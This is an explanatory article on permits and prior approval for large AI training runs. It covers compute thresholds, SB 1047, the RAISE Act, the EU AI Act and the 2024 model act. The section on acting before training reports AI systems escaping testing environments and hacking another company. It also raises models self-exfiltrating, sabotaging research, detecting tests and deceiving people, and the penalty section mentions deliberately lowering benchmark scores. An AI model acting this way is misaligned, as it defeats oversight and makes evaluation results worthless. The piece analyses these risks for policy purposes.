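# Permits and prior approval for large AI training runs

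## What a training permit is and where it sits in building a model

A training permit is a regulator's approval that an AI developer legally needs before starting a training run above a set size. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially extends an AI model, and most proposals measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Permits are aimed at frontier models, the most capable of their time. Between five and ten American firms build these models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

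No government appears to require such a permit yet, so claims about how one would work rest on bills, calculations about computing, or the record of agencies that approve other things in advance. The most similar existing approval is the construction permit for a nuclear reactor, which the owner needs before building starts. Drug approval is less similar because the agency judges a finished product.

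### From chips to release

Building a frontier model starts with getting chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all rented. Epoch AI estimates that the wait is close to zero for renting a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and about half a year for buying tens of thousands. A new one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026.

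Researchers then try out ideas in smaller runs, and together these cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, a permit required only for single large runs would not cover most of a lab's research unless the experiments also grew past the threshold.

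Pre-training, the large initial run, starts with a network of random numbers that has no abilities. Developers adjust these numbers, the model's weights, by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Post-training once took roughly 1% of a model's training computation. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to keep rising.

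After further testing, the developer can use the model internally, release it to customers, or use it internally for some time before releasing it. Outsiders see little of the internal use. The stages also overlap in practice, so "before training" is a less definite point than it sounds. A company that keeps extending one model starts several training runs, and a permit law has to specify which of them need approval.

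A regulator could require a license at the hardware stage, at training or at deployment. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Lawmakers could instead require a single license covering all three stages before a developer starts. Or they could license only deployment and refuse developers who had trained carelessly. Developers could then start training without waiting for approval, but they might spend heavily on a model they would not be allowed to sell.

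A training permit in the strict sense belongs after the chips are in place and before the large run begins.

### How big a run is and how long it lasts

The usual measure is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. One operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). The similar term FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

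Anyone who knows four things about a run can estimate its size:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A run might use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, with each chip having a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the figure Denain and Wu use for a chip of the H100 generation. At 30% utilization, toward the upper end of their 15 to 35% range for pre-training, the run would use about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. It would pass 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in several American proposals, on about day 39. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 15% utilization and 2.7 × 10^26 at 35%. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, so the 30% estimate is somewhat low but of a similar size.

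The developer knows all four inputs, at least roughly, before the run starts. Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that companies plan these runs carefully because so much money is at stake. This advance knowledge largely explains why permit proposals rely on a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies, since very few other facts about a model are available so early. The count depends on which stages of training are included. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

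According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold a year. In Epoch's longer series, which covers AI models since 2010, compute grew 4.4-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch could identify as of mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but companies have become reluctant to publish their compute figures and larger runs may well exist.

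The trend has also been uneven. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected growth to resume. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons other writers have offered for the lull: companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance.

The length of a permit review is naturally compared with the length of the training run. A two-week review is short next to a three-month run, but a one-year review would last four times as long as the run. In Epoch AI's data, training took 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3. Epoch AI also found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. It calculated that rather than train for more than about nine months, a developer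 would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach that limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

That trend deserves some caution. Runs have lengthened a great deal since GPT-3, which took 15 days in 2020, but the four models above were released over two years and show no lengthening. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes, for the sake of argument, that a new run takes three months, which is a sensible working figure.

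### The ladder of legal duties

A training permit is one of the heavier duties a legislature could impose on AI developers. Unlike the lighter duties, which often go by similar names in political debate, it requires the developer to wait for someone else's approval.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Must it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give out information about its models or methods | No |
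| Notification duty | Tell a regulator about a run | No |
| Self-certification | Determine for itself that it meets the legal conditions | Only for its own checks |
| Release gate | Put a finished model through a review or approval | Yes, before release |
| Training permit | Obtain approval for a run above the threshold | Yes, before training |
| Ban | Refrain from the run altogether | Waiting does not help |

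Disclosure is the lightest requirement. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations, but they did not need an answer before going ahead. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's AI Act is closer to self-certification, since providers must assess and mitigate the risks of their own models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans and let them proceed on that basis.

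Release gates vary in strength. Four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, proposed a framework with licensing before deployment, under which a developer could not release a model until it was approved. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is weaker. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could prohibit a model's release or use only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A developer could release a model by default and would have to stop only if the government won in court.

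The titles of the strictest proposals don't reliably show whether they are permits or bans. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is clearly a permit system, since it requires approval before the largest models are trained or deployed. The Ban Superintelligence Act is titled as a ban, but Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it as a permit system in practice, with a new federal department deciding who may work on "advanced" AI.

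You can tell a permit from a notification duty more reliably by checking what happens when the regulator doesn't respond than by reading the bill's title. A developer that only has to notify the regulator can go ahead with the run. If it needs a permit, it has to leave the chips idle or use them for something else until the regulator approves the run, unless the law makes an exception for missed deadlines.

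### Why act before training at all

The main reason is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. This argument is set out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse a powerful system. A model with goals its makers never intended could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. A test just before public release comes too late for all of these. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds the risk of accidental release, citing Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked.

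Escapes from testing were once hypothetical, but some have since been reported. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

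This argument shows fairly convincingly that release is the wrong place to put the only checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint belongs before training. A rule that required tests and safeguards before *internal use* would deal with misuse by staff and with a good part of the danger from misbehaving models, and the developer could still train without a permit. METR itself recommends earlier testing, better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, tighter security and more disclosure, but does not call for a permit.

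Theft is the risk that a training permit is best suited to prevent. A company can end the danger from a model's use by taking it offline or telling its staff to stop using it. But the trained weights stay worth stealing for as long as they exist, so security has to be in place before the run produces them. Smith makes the same point with the example of a rival state stealing a frontier model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster. A regulator could inspect that cluster before training starts.

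The main objection to training permits is that officials must decide before there is a trained model to test. When a developer applies, it has only a plan, a data set and an untrained network, so officials have less evidence than they would during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate large AI companies as a whole than individual models, argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect.

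Forecasting helps only a little, because researchers can predict from training compute how a model's average error will fall, but specific abilities are less predictable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early GPT-3 models, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but this offers a regulator little reassurance because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing.

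The objection is serious, but weaker than it seems. Tests on finished models are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A release gate therefore has the same problem to a lesser degree. Some things can also be inspected before a run, including its planned size, the security of the site and the developer's commitments about when to stop.

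Smith suggests partly addressing the problem by making a development license conditional on evaluations at regular intervals during training. The regulator would get its first evidence about the model itself weeks after approving the run, and would need the power to halt the run.

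## Duties that start before training without a regulator's approval

Lawmakers have several times regulated what developers do before training, without giving any official the power to delay a run. California's SB 1047 went furthest, but no version made a developer wait for a regulator's approval, though people often describe it as a licensing bill. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act rely on notification. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), both signed in 2025, mainly require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks.

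None of these rules sets a calendar date or a waiting period. The earliest lawful start depends on what the developer itself has done.

| Rule | Status | Earliest lawful start of training | What could postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft | Amended during 2024 | Once the developer had found the model safe, or had put safeguards in place and judged the remaining risk acceptable | Its own safety work, new state guidance |
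| SB 1047, final text | Vetoed in 2024 | Once safeguards and a written protocol were in place | Preparation, cloud providers' customer checks, a court injunction |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Any time | Nothing in the reporting rule |
| EU AI Act | In force | Any time | Nothing in the notification rule |
| SB 53 | In force | Any time | Apparently nothing |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | For a large developer, probably once it has filed a statement and paid a fee | A missing or outdated filing, an unpaid fee |

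### SB 1047's first draft

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (SB 1047) in the California Legislature on February 7, 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

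A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters much easier to cause. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes others might make to the model after training.

The bill spelled out one way to reach a positive determination. The planned model had to perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination. This route would have suited companies some way behind the frontier, but a company building the most capable model of its time could hardly have used it.

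A developer that reached a positive determination had to send a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and could then start training. The Division could review annual compliance reports, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General about violations, but it had no power to approve or reject a training run.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train without a license, but it first had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and give the Division a copy. It also could not start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. This last rule was the strictest limit on training in any version of the bill, and the developer applied it itself.

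The Division did have some indirect influence. Developers on this second route had to implement all applicable guidance before training, including the Division's own, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria the Division set. New guidance could therefore have delayed a run that was nearly ready. This was the closest SB 1047 came to giving a regulator control over the start of training, but it fell short of a permit requirement because guidance applies to every developer and doesn't require an official to rule on individual applications.

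### How the safety determination disappeared

The Legislature softened the rules for this determination in steps. The March 20 version protected developers that made a positive determination wrongly but in good faith, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. Such a developer would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

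Later in April, the California Legislature made a larger change to the bill, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Legislators replaced the word "require" with "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". A developer could now skip the assessment and put the safeguards in place instead. By June 5, the amended text required only "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. It also excluded models whose training compute cost $100 million or less.

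The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that developers still faced a catch-22 because they would have to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had determined that it was safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this argument at length in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June 18 hearing.

The Chamber's argument misdescribed the bill. The exemption was optional, and a developer without one could train under the safeguards. But the Chamber had found a real weakness. Under both the exemption and the bar on starting a risky run, the developer had to judge a model that did not exist yet, as a regulator would have to do under a permit system.

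The committee agreed that a safety assessment before training was confusing. It also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill based on the idea that all models of that size are risky, so it removed the exemption. The committee's list of pre-training duties and the final bill both omit the ban on starting a training run that carried unreasonable risk, though a similar ban remained for using or releasing a finished model.

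The same amendments added a requirement closer to an approval, though at a later stage. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Legislature later dropped this requirement too, and the final bill required yearly audits instead.

### What the final bill required before training

Both houses passed the California Legislature's final text in late August 2024. Before the initial training of a covered model, a developer had to:

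- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which covered the training run itself as well as every copy of the model that the developer controlled;
- adopt a written safety and security protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it;
- publish the protocol, with redactions, and send that version to the Attorney General;
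- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against severe harm.

The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model, including whether someone could use it to build another dangerous model. It also had to state the conditions for a shutdown. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted protocol, but the developer did not have to wait for a review before training. The developer would have sent the state much of the other information later: reports of safety incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use outside training and testing.

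SB 1047 combined self-certification with disclosure. The Assembly committee said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The committee supported the bill, so its statement is not enough evidence on its own, but the text of the successive versions confirms it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

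### What could still have delayed a run

Duties that start before training can delay a developer even when no regulator has to approve the run. Under SB 1047, the most obvious burden was preparation. The Assembly committee argued that the required risk assessments resembled what leading companies already claimed to do, so the paperwork would probably have been modest for them. They could also have done it while the data center for the run was being built, so the bill would have delayed training only if the safety work was still unfinished when everything else was ready.

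The security duty was the most likely cause of delay. The bill would have required protections "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from attackers with the skill and resources of a state. It didn't define how much protection was enough, and no official would have confirmed in advance that a company had met the standard, whereas a permit process ends with a decision. Under self-certification, cautious lawyers might have delayed a run longer than the bill required, though this is a guess about behavior and the bill never took effect.

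The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a run with $100 million of compute, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Fines this large applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped its protocol but harmed nobody would probably not have paid them.

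SB 1047 became stricter about injunctions between its first draft and its final text. In the first draft, courts could order a halt only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The final text lists injunctions separately from fines and attaches no such condition. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* draws the same distinction. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a judge to stop a run that began without a protocol, even if nothing had gone wrong. This was the only way the state could have interrupted training directly. But the state would have had to find a violation, sue and persuade a court, and the run could have continued until a judge ordered it to stop.

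When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster also had to collect the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. If the customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator had to repeat the assessment before each use. A cloud company that wanted the business would have had a strong incentive to finish the assessment quickly.

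### Notification in the United States and Europe

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required much less of developers before training. Its reporting rule covered "planned" as well as ongoing training above 10^26 operations, so a company could have to report a run before it began. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and to share the results of safety tests. The order appears to have contained no waiting period and no procedure for refusing a run. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty to report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that most state bills still refer to the order's 10^26 threshold.

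The EU's rule starts at a tenth of that size. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the 10^25 threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the second condition will usually be met before training ends and often before it begins.

Even a developer that did not foresee crossing the threshold would have to report early in a large run. The example run in the previous section, with 100,000 chips and 2.3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days, would pass 10^25 operations on about day 4. The notice would be due by about day 18, with some 72 days of training left. The Commission could then ask questions during the run, but the developer would not have to pause training in the meantime.

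The lower threshold also covers many more models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it makes outside audits optional and omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The bill appears to define a frontier developer as one that has trained or started training a frontier model, so a newcomer's duties would begin with its first large run. An established developer must have its framework in place when it starts the next run, but it doesn't need a new clearance. The report on each new model is due when the developer deploys that model.

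New York's RAISE Act looks similar, and the state's legislators amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act applies its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

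New York also has a provision closer to a condition on training than anything in SB 53. Under the New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a "required share", presumably of the cost of oversight. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

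If "develop" includes training, which is the natural reading, a large company will need to file before it trains a frontier model in New York. This should have little effect on timing. A company could start several runs under one filing, because the statement identifies the developer and lasts two years unless the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A first-time developer may fall outside the rule, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a frontier developer as someone who *has trained* such a model. The new office could cause some delay if it asked for a lot of information or treated each planned run as a material change. But a company meets the condition by filing and paying, and does not need the office to approve the run.

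## Bills that would require approval to train

A few proposals would have a government agency decide whether a developer can train a model, a decision that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act leave to the developer. The clearest example is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would require a company to get a separate training permit for each of its most capable systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is harder to classify. It would halt the largest training runs and later require developers to hold a federal charter, which appears to cover a whole company rather than one run.

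### A company applies under the 2024 Act

The 2024 Act is model legislation, a complete draft that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy organization, published in the hope that lawmakers would use it. According to the group's *Release* (2024), the draft would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with powers over permits, hardware monitoring and emergencies.

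The release lists only the main provisions. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a much fuller account, going through the draft section by section and quoting some clauses while paraphrasing others. The details of the permit process given here therefore come from one reader's commentary, and some of the wording may be less exact than the bill's.

A hypothetical company with 100,000 installed chips plans the 90-day run from the earlier example, which totals 2.3 × 10^26 operations. It must first work out which of four tiers its model belongs to.

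| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those under 10^24 operations in the final training run | Apparently nothing |
| Medium | At first, those with at least 10^24 operations that meet no higher tier's criteria | Register a training plan and test the model monthly |
| High | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
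| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The company's cluster would pass 10^24 operations a little over nine hours into the run. A firm with about 430 of the same chips would reach that total in 90 days, so the medium tier would cover far more than the few companies at the frontier. Although thezvi liked much of the draft, he thought the threshold was too low.

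A medium-tier developer would register its system instead of getting a permit, stating who was training it, where, for what purpose, and the maximum computing power they would use. Under the draft, the developer would also have to give the system's final benchmark scores at this point, even though the model would not yet have been trained.

Monthly testing would follow. If the model scored 80% on any benchmark on a list, the developer would have to report this and stop training, because the system would now count as high-concern. A developer that initially had only a duty to notify could therefore need a permit partway through training, after it had already paid for the chips. A developer that expected good scores would do better to apply for a permit at the start.

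A fixed score also covers more developers as models improve. The agency would have to review the high-tier thresholds by September 1 each year and correct any that were inadequate. thezvi wanted it to also check whether each threshold was still necessary, since otherwise the yearly review could easily end up only tightening the rules.

None of this would help the imaginary company, because it wants to build one of the most capable models of its time, and that alone puts the model in the high tier.

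A developer would also have to hope that its model stayed out of the top tier. When writing the requirements for that tier, the agency was to consider whether developers had mathematical proofs that a system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably behave as intended. It also had to consider whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. In thezvi's view, no current system could pass such tests, so the permit system would become a ban at this level. That is probably right if the agency treated every item as a condition, but it only had to consider them and could have written milder requirements.

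### Four permits for one model

A high-concern system would need four separate permits:

- **Hardware.** This permit covers one particular collection of chips. A company that wants to change or expand it substantially has to apply again.
- **Training.** This covers one particular system. If the developer wants features that were not in the original application, it needs a new permit.
- **Model weights.** This covers possession of one set of weights.
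- **Deployment.** This covers the final version of a model and a specified group of users. A substantial change to either requires a new application.

Systems that already existed would be exempt under a grandfather clause.

Some of the waits for these permits could overlap with each other or with other work. The company could apply for the hardware permit during the two years or so that a large data center takes to build. It would need the weights permit by the time the run produced weights worth protecting, so it could presumably apply for that permit and the training permit together. The training and deployment permits are harder to get without delaying release. If the agency took 60 days to review each application, a company with a 90-day training run would need 210 days to get from its training application to release. It could save the first 60 days by applying before the chips were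 ready, but it could apply for deployment only after training, because that application concerns the finished model.

The rule about new features could cause more trouble than the number of permits. thezvi could not tell what counted as a feature, and suspected that the rule, read literally, might cover small changes to the product built around a model. Developers change their plans when tests go badly or unexpectedly well. If video handling counted as a feature, a company that decided to add it in the second month would have to apply again. Lawyers would probably respond by listing every feature the company might want, which would protect the company but make the application less informative to the agency.

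Under the draft, a developer might get permission to train a model but have little prospect of publishing its weights for anyone to download. The deployment criteria included tracing a model's use and being able to shut it down, which a developer cannot do once others have copies. By thezvi's count, such a model would fail five of the eight criteria. The draft did tell the agency to weigh the benefits of open-source systems against the risks, and it ruled out automatic decisions.

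### The fast-track form

Under the draft, some applicants could use a form of less than two pages. Its examples of systems suitable for this form were self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for locating minerals, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

The imaginary company's general-purpose model would not qualify for the fast track, but the company might be tempted to describe it as something narrower. This is the fast track's weak point, because its list sorts systems by what people use them for, while the danger depends on what they can do. Jules Robins, whose comments on the draft were published by thezvi, gave the example of a model built to predict supply and demand. The best way to do that might be to forecast events all over the world, and a model trained to do so could acquire very broad abilities.

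The short form would make the most sense for companies that slightly adjust an existing model. A retailer that fine-tunes a large model to recommend products adds little risk, so a full review would waste time. If the drafters mainly had such cases in mind, as thezvi suspected, a limit on additional training would have described them better than a list of industries.

### Three judges and 60 days

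The company's full application would go to a panel of three "AI Judges", who are human officials appointed by the head of the agency. The agency would pick the three at random for each case, and private technical evaluators would help them. The panel could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. Its scoring criteria would include the applicant's reputation, so it could refuse a company that had followed every written rule.

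Selecting reviewers at random makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly reviewer, or for an administration to steer a rival's application to a hostile one. But two similar companies could get different answers, and a rejected company could make small changes and resubmit in the hope of drawing a more favorable panel. thezvi also doubted that strangers who grade an application once are well placed to help a developer make a run safer. A permanent team that knew the company's earlier models would probably be faster, but it would also be easier to capture.

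The panel was supposed to decide within 60 days, compared with 90 days in S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill. A 60-day wait is substantial but not prohibitive for a 90-day training run. However, the draft allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to meet this schedule, so the 60 days were closer to a target than a guarantee. Thezvi's account does not mention deemed approval, a rule that treats an application as approved when the agency misses its deadline, and without such a rule the company would have to keep waiting.

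### Appeals and penalties

A company denied approval could appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which could consider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards, arguing that criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst mistake there is to convict an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model.

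That objection leaves out the time lost to appeals. The company cannot lawfully train while an appeal is pending, so each further attempt gives competitors more time. Not all challenges would come from companies. Robins noted with approval that a second official inside the agency, apparently the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, would have legal standing to contest decisions by its head that were not cautious enough. If that official could also contest permits the agency had granted, a company might win approval and still be unsure whether to start training.

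The criminal penalties were severe but uneven. Training a system after a rejection, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit or lying on an application was a felony, with a prison term of 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanor, with a term of six months to a year. This would have given a company that expected a refusal an incentive not to apply, because it would have faced a much lighter charge. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to avoid scrutiny was also a misdemeanor, even though those scores could decide whether a developer needed a permit.

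The gap would matter less for the imaginary company than for a small one, because officials could hardly overlook a cluster of 100,000 chips and the draft provided for tracking high-performance hardware.

The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, which only Congress could extend. During the emergency, the president could suspend permits already granted, seize weights or impose a general moratorium.

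### The 2025 rewrite

The Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, ten times the cost threshold in SB 1047, so it would not cover a firm with 430 chips.

The new threshold might exempt even some frontier companies, depending on which spending counts. Final training runs account for only a small share of research computing, so a company could spend several billion dollars on research computing in a year and still keep its largest run below $1 billion.

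The rewrite kept permits, but it is unclear whether it still requires approval before training. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes "permitting based on independent private audits" without specifying when a developer needs the permit. Before a run, auditors could inspect a company's security and plans, but not the model's abilities. The group promoted the new version mainly for its testing requirements, which is at least as consistent with requiring approval before release as before training.

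Using private auditors could also shift delays from the agency to the auditors. In the 2024 draft, outside evaluators assisted a government panel, which did the judging. If the permit depends mainly on an audit, the agency has less to do and a company can hire an auditor as soon as it has a plan. But few firms can assess a frontier model, so companies might have to wait for an auditor instead. Auditors whom developers choose and pay would also have some reason to be lenient.

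### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill is H.R. 10538 in the House, which Wilkins calls the Ban Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary pause on advanced AI, followed by a system of federal approval.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary dates from the bill's announcement in early September, and the bill's text was introduced later that month. Under that text, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system meets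 the first definition if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a higher bar than matching people across a broad range of tasks, and would leave more room for lawful development.

Either version depends on what the finished system can do, which a developer cannot know for certain before training. A company might therefore train a model with the government's permission and find afterward that the model was illegal, in which case the new department would supervise its destruction.

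Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign, which is much weaker than a ban. Current models can already deceive people, so a strict ban on that ability would probably rule out most frontier training. But according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers would have a chance to correct a model first.

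### A pause without an end date

The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A developer with about 4,300 chips like the imaginary company's would reach that total in 90 days. By a count CSIS cited, about eighteen existing models were above this threshold in May 2026. The department's secretary could move the threshold as the technology advanced, according to Wilkins.

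In its announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders defended the pause by noting that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI had made similar commitments. A law would make such a pause compulsory and apply it to every covered developer at once, whereas the companies had promised to stop only when their own systems became too risky.

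Stan says the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has a date. For a rough comparison, the 2024 model act gave a new agency 12 months to define its top tier and 30 months to write the deployment requirements. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence worked at a similar speed, the pause would last between one and two and a half years, and the department would start considering applications only after that.

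Setting up the department could easily take longer, because it would be a new cabinet-level agency that needed money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary. Companies could not train while the department lacked staff, whereas most regulatory laws leave companies free to carry on when an agency has none. Opponents of AI development could prolong this pause by delaying the money or the confirmation, and opponents of the department could do the same unintentionally.

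The bill would make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy, but American developers would have to pause whether or not developers in other countries did. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to this.

### What the charter would cover

Stan reports that after the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The wording suggests that the charter would cover a company rather than each training run. Similarly, a bank needs a charter to open but does not apply again for each loan.

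In other accounts, approval comes later. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

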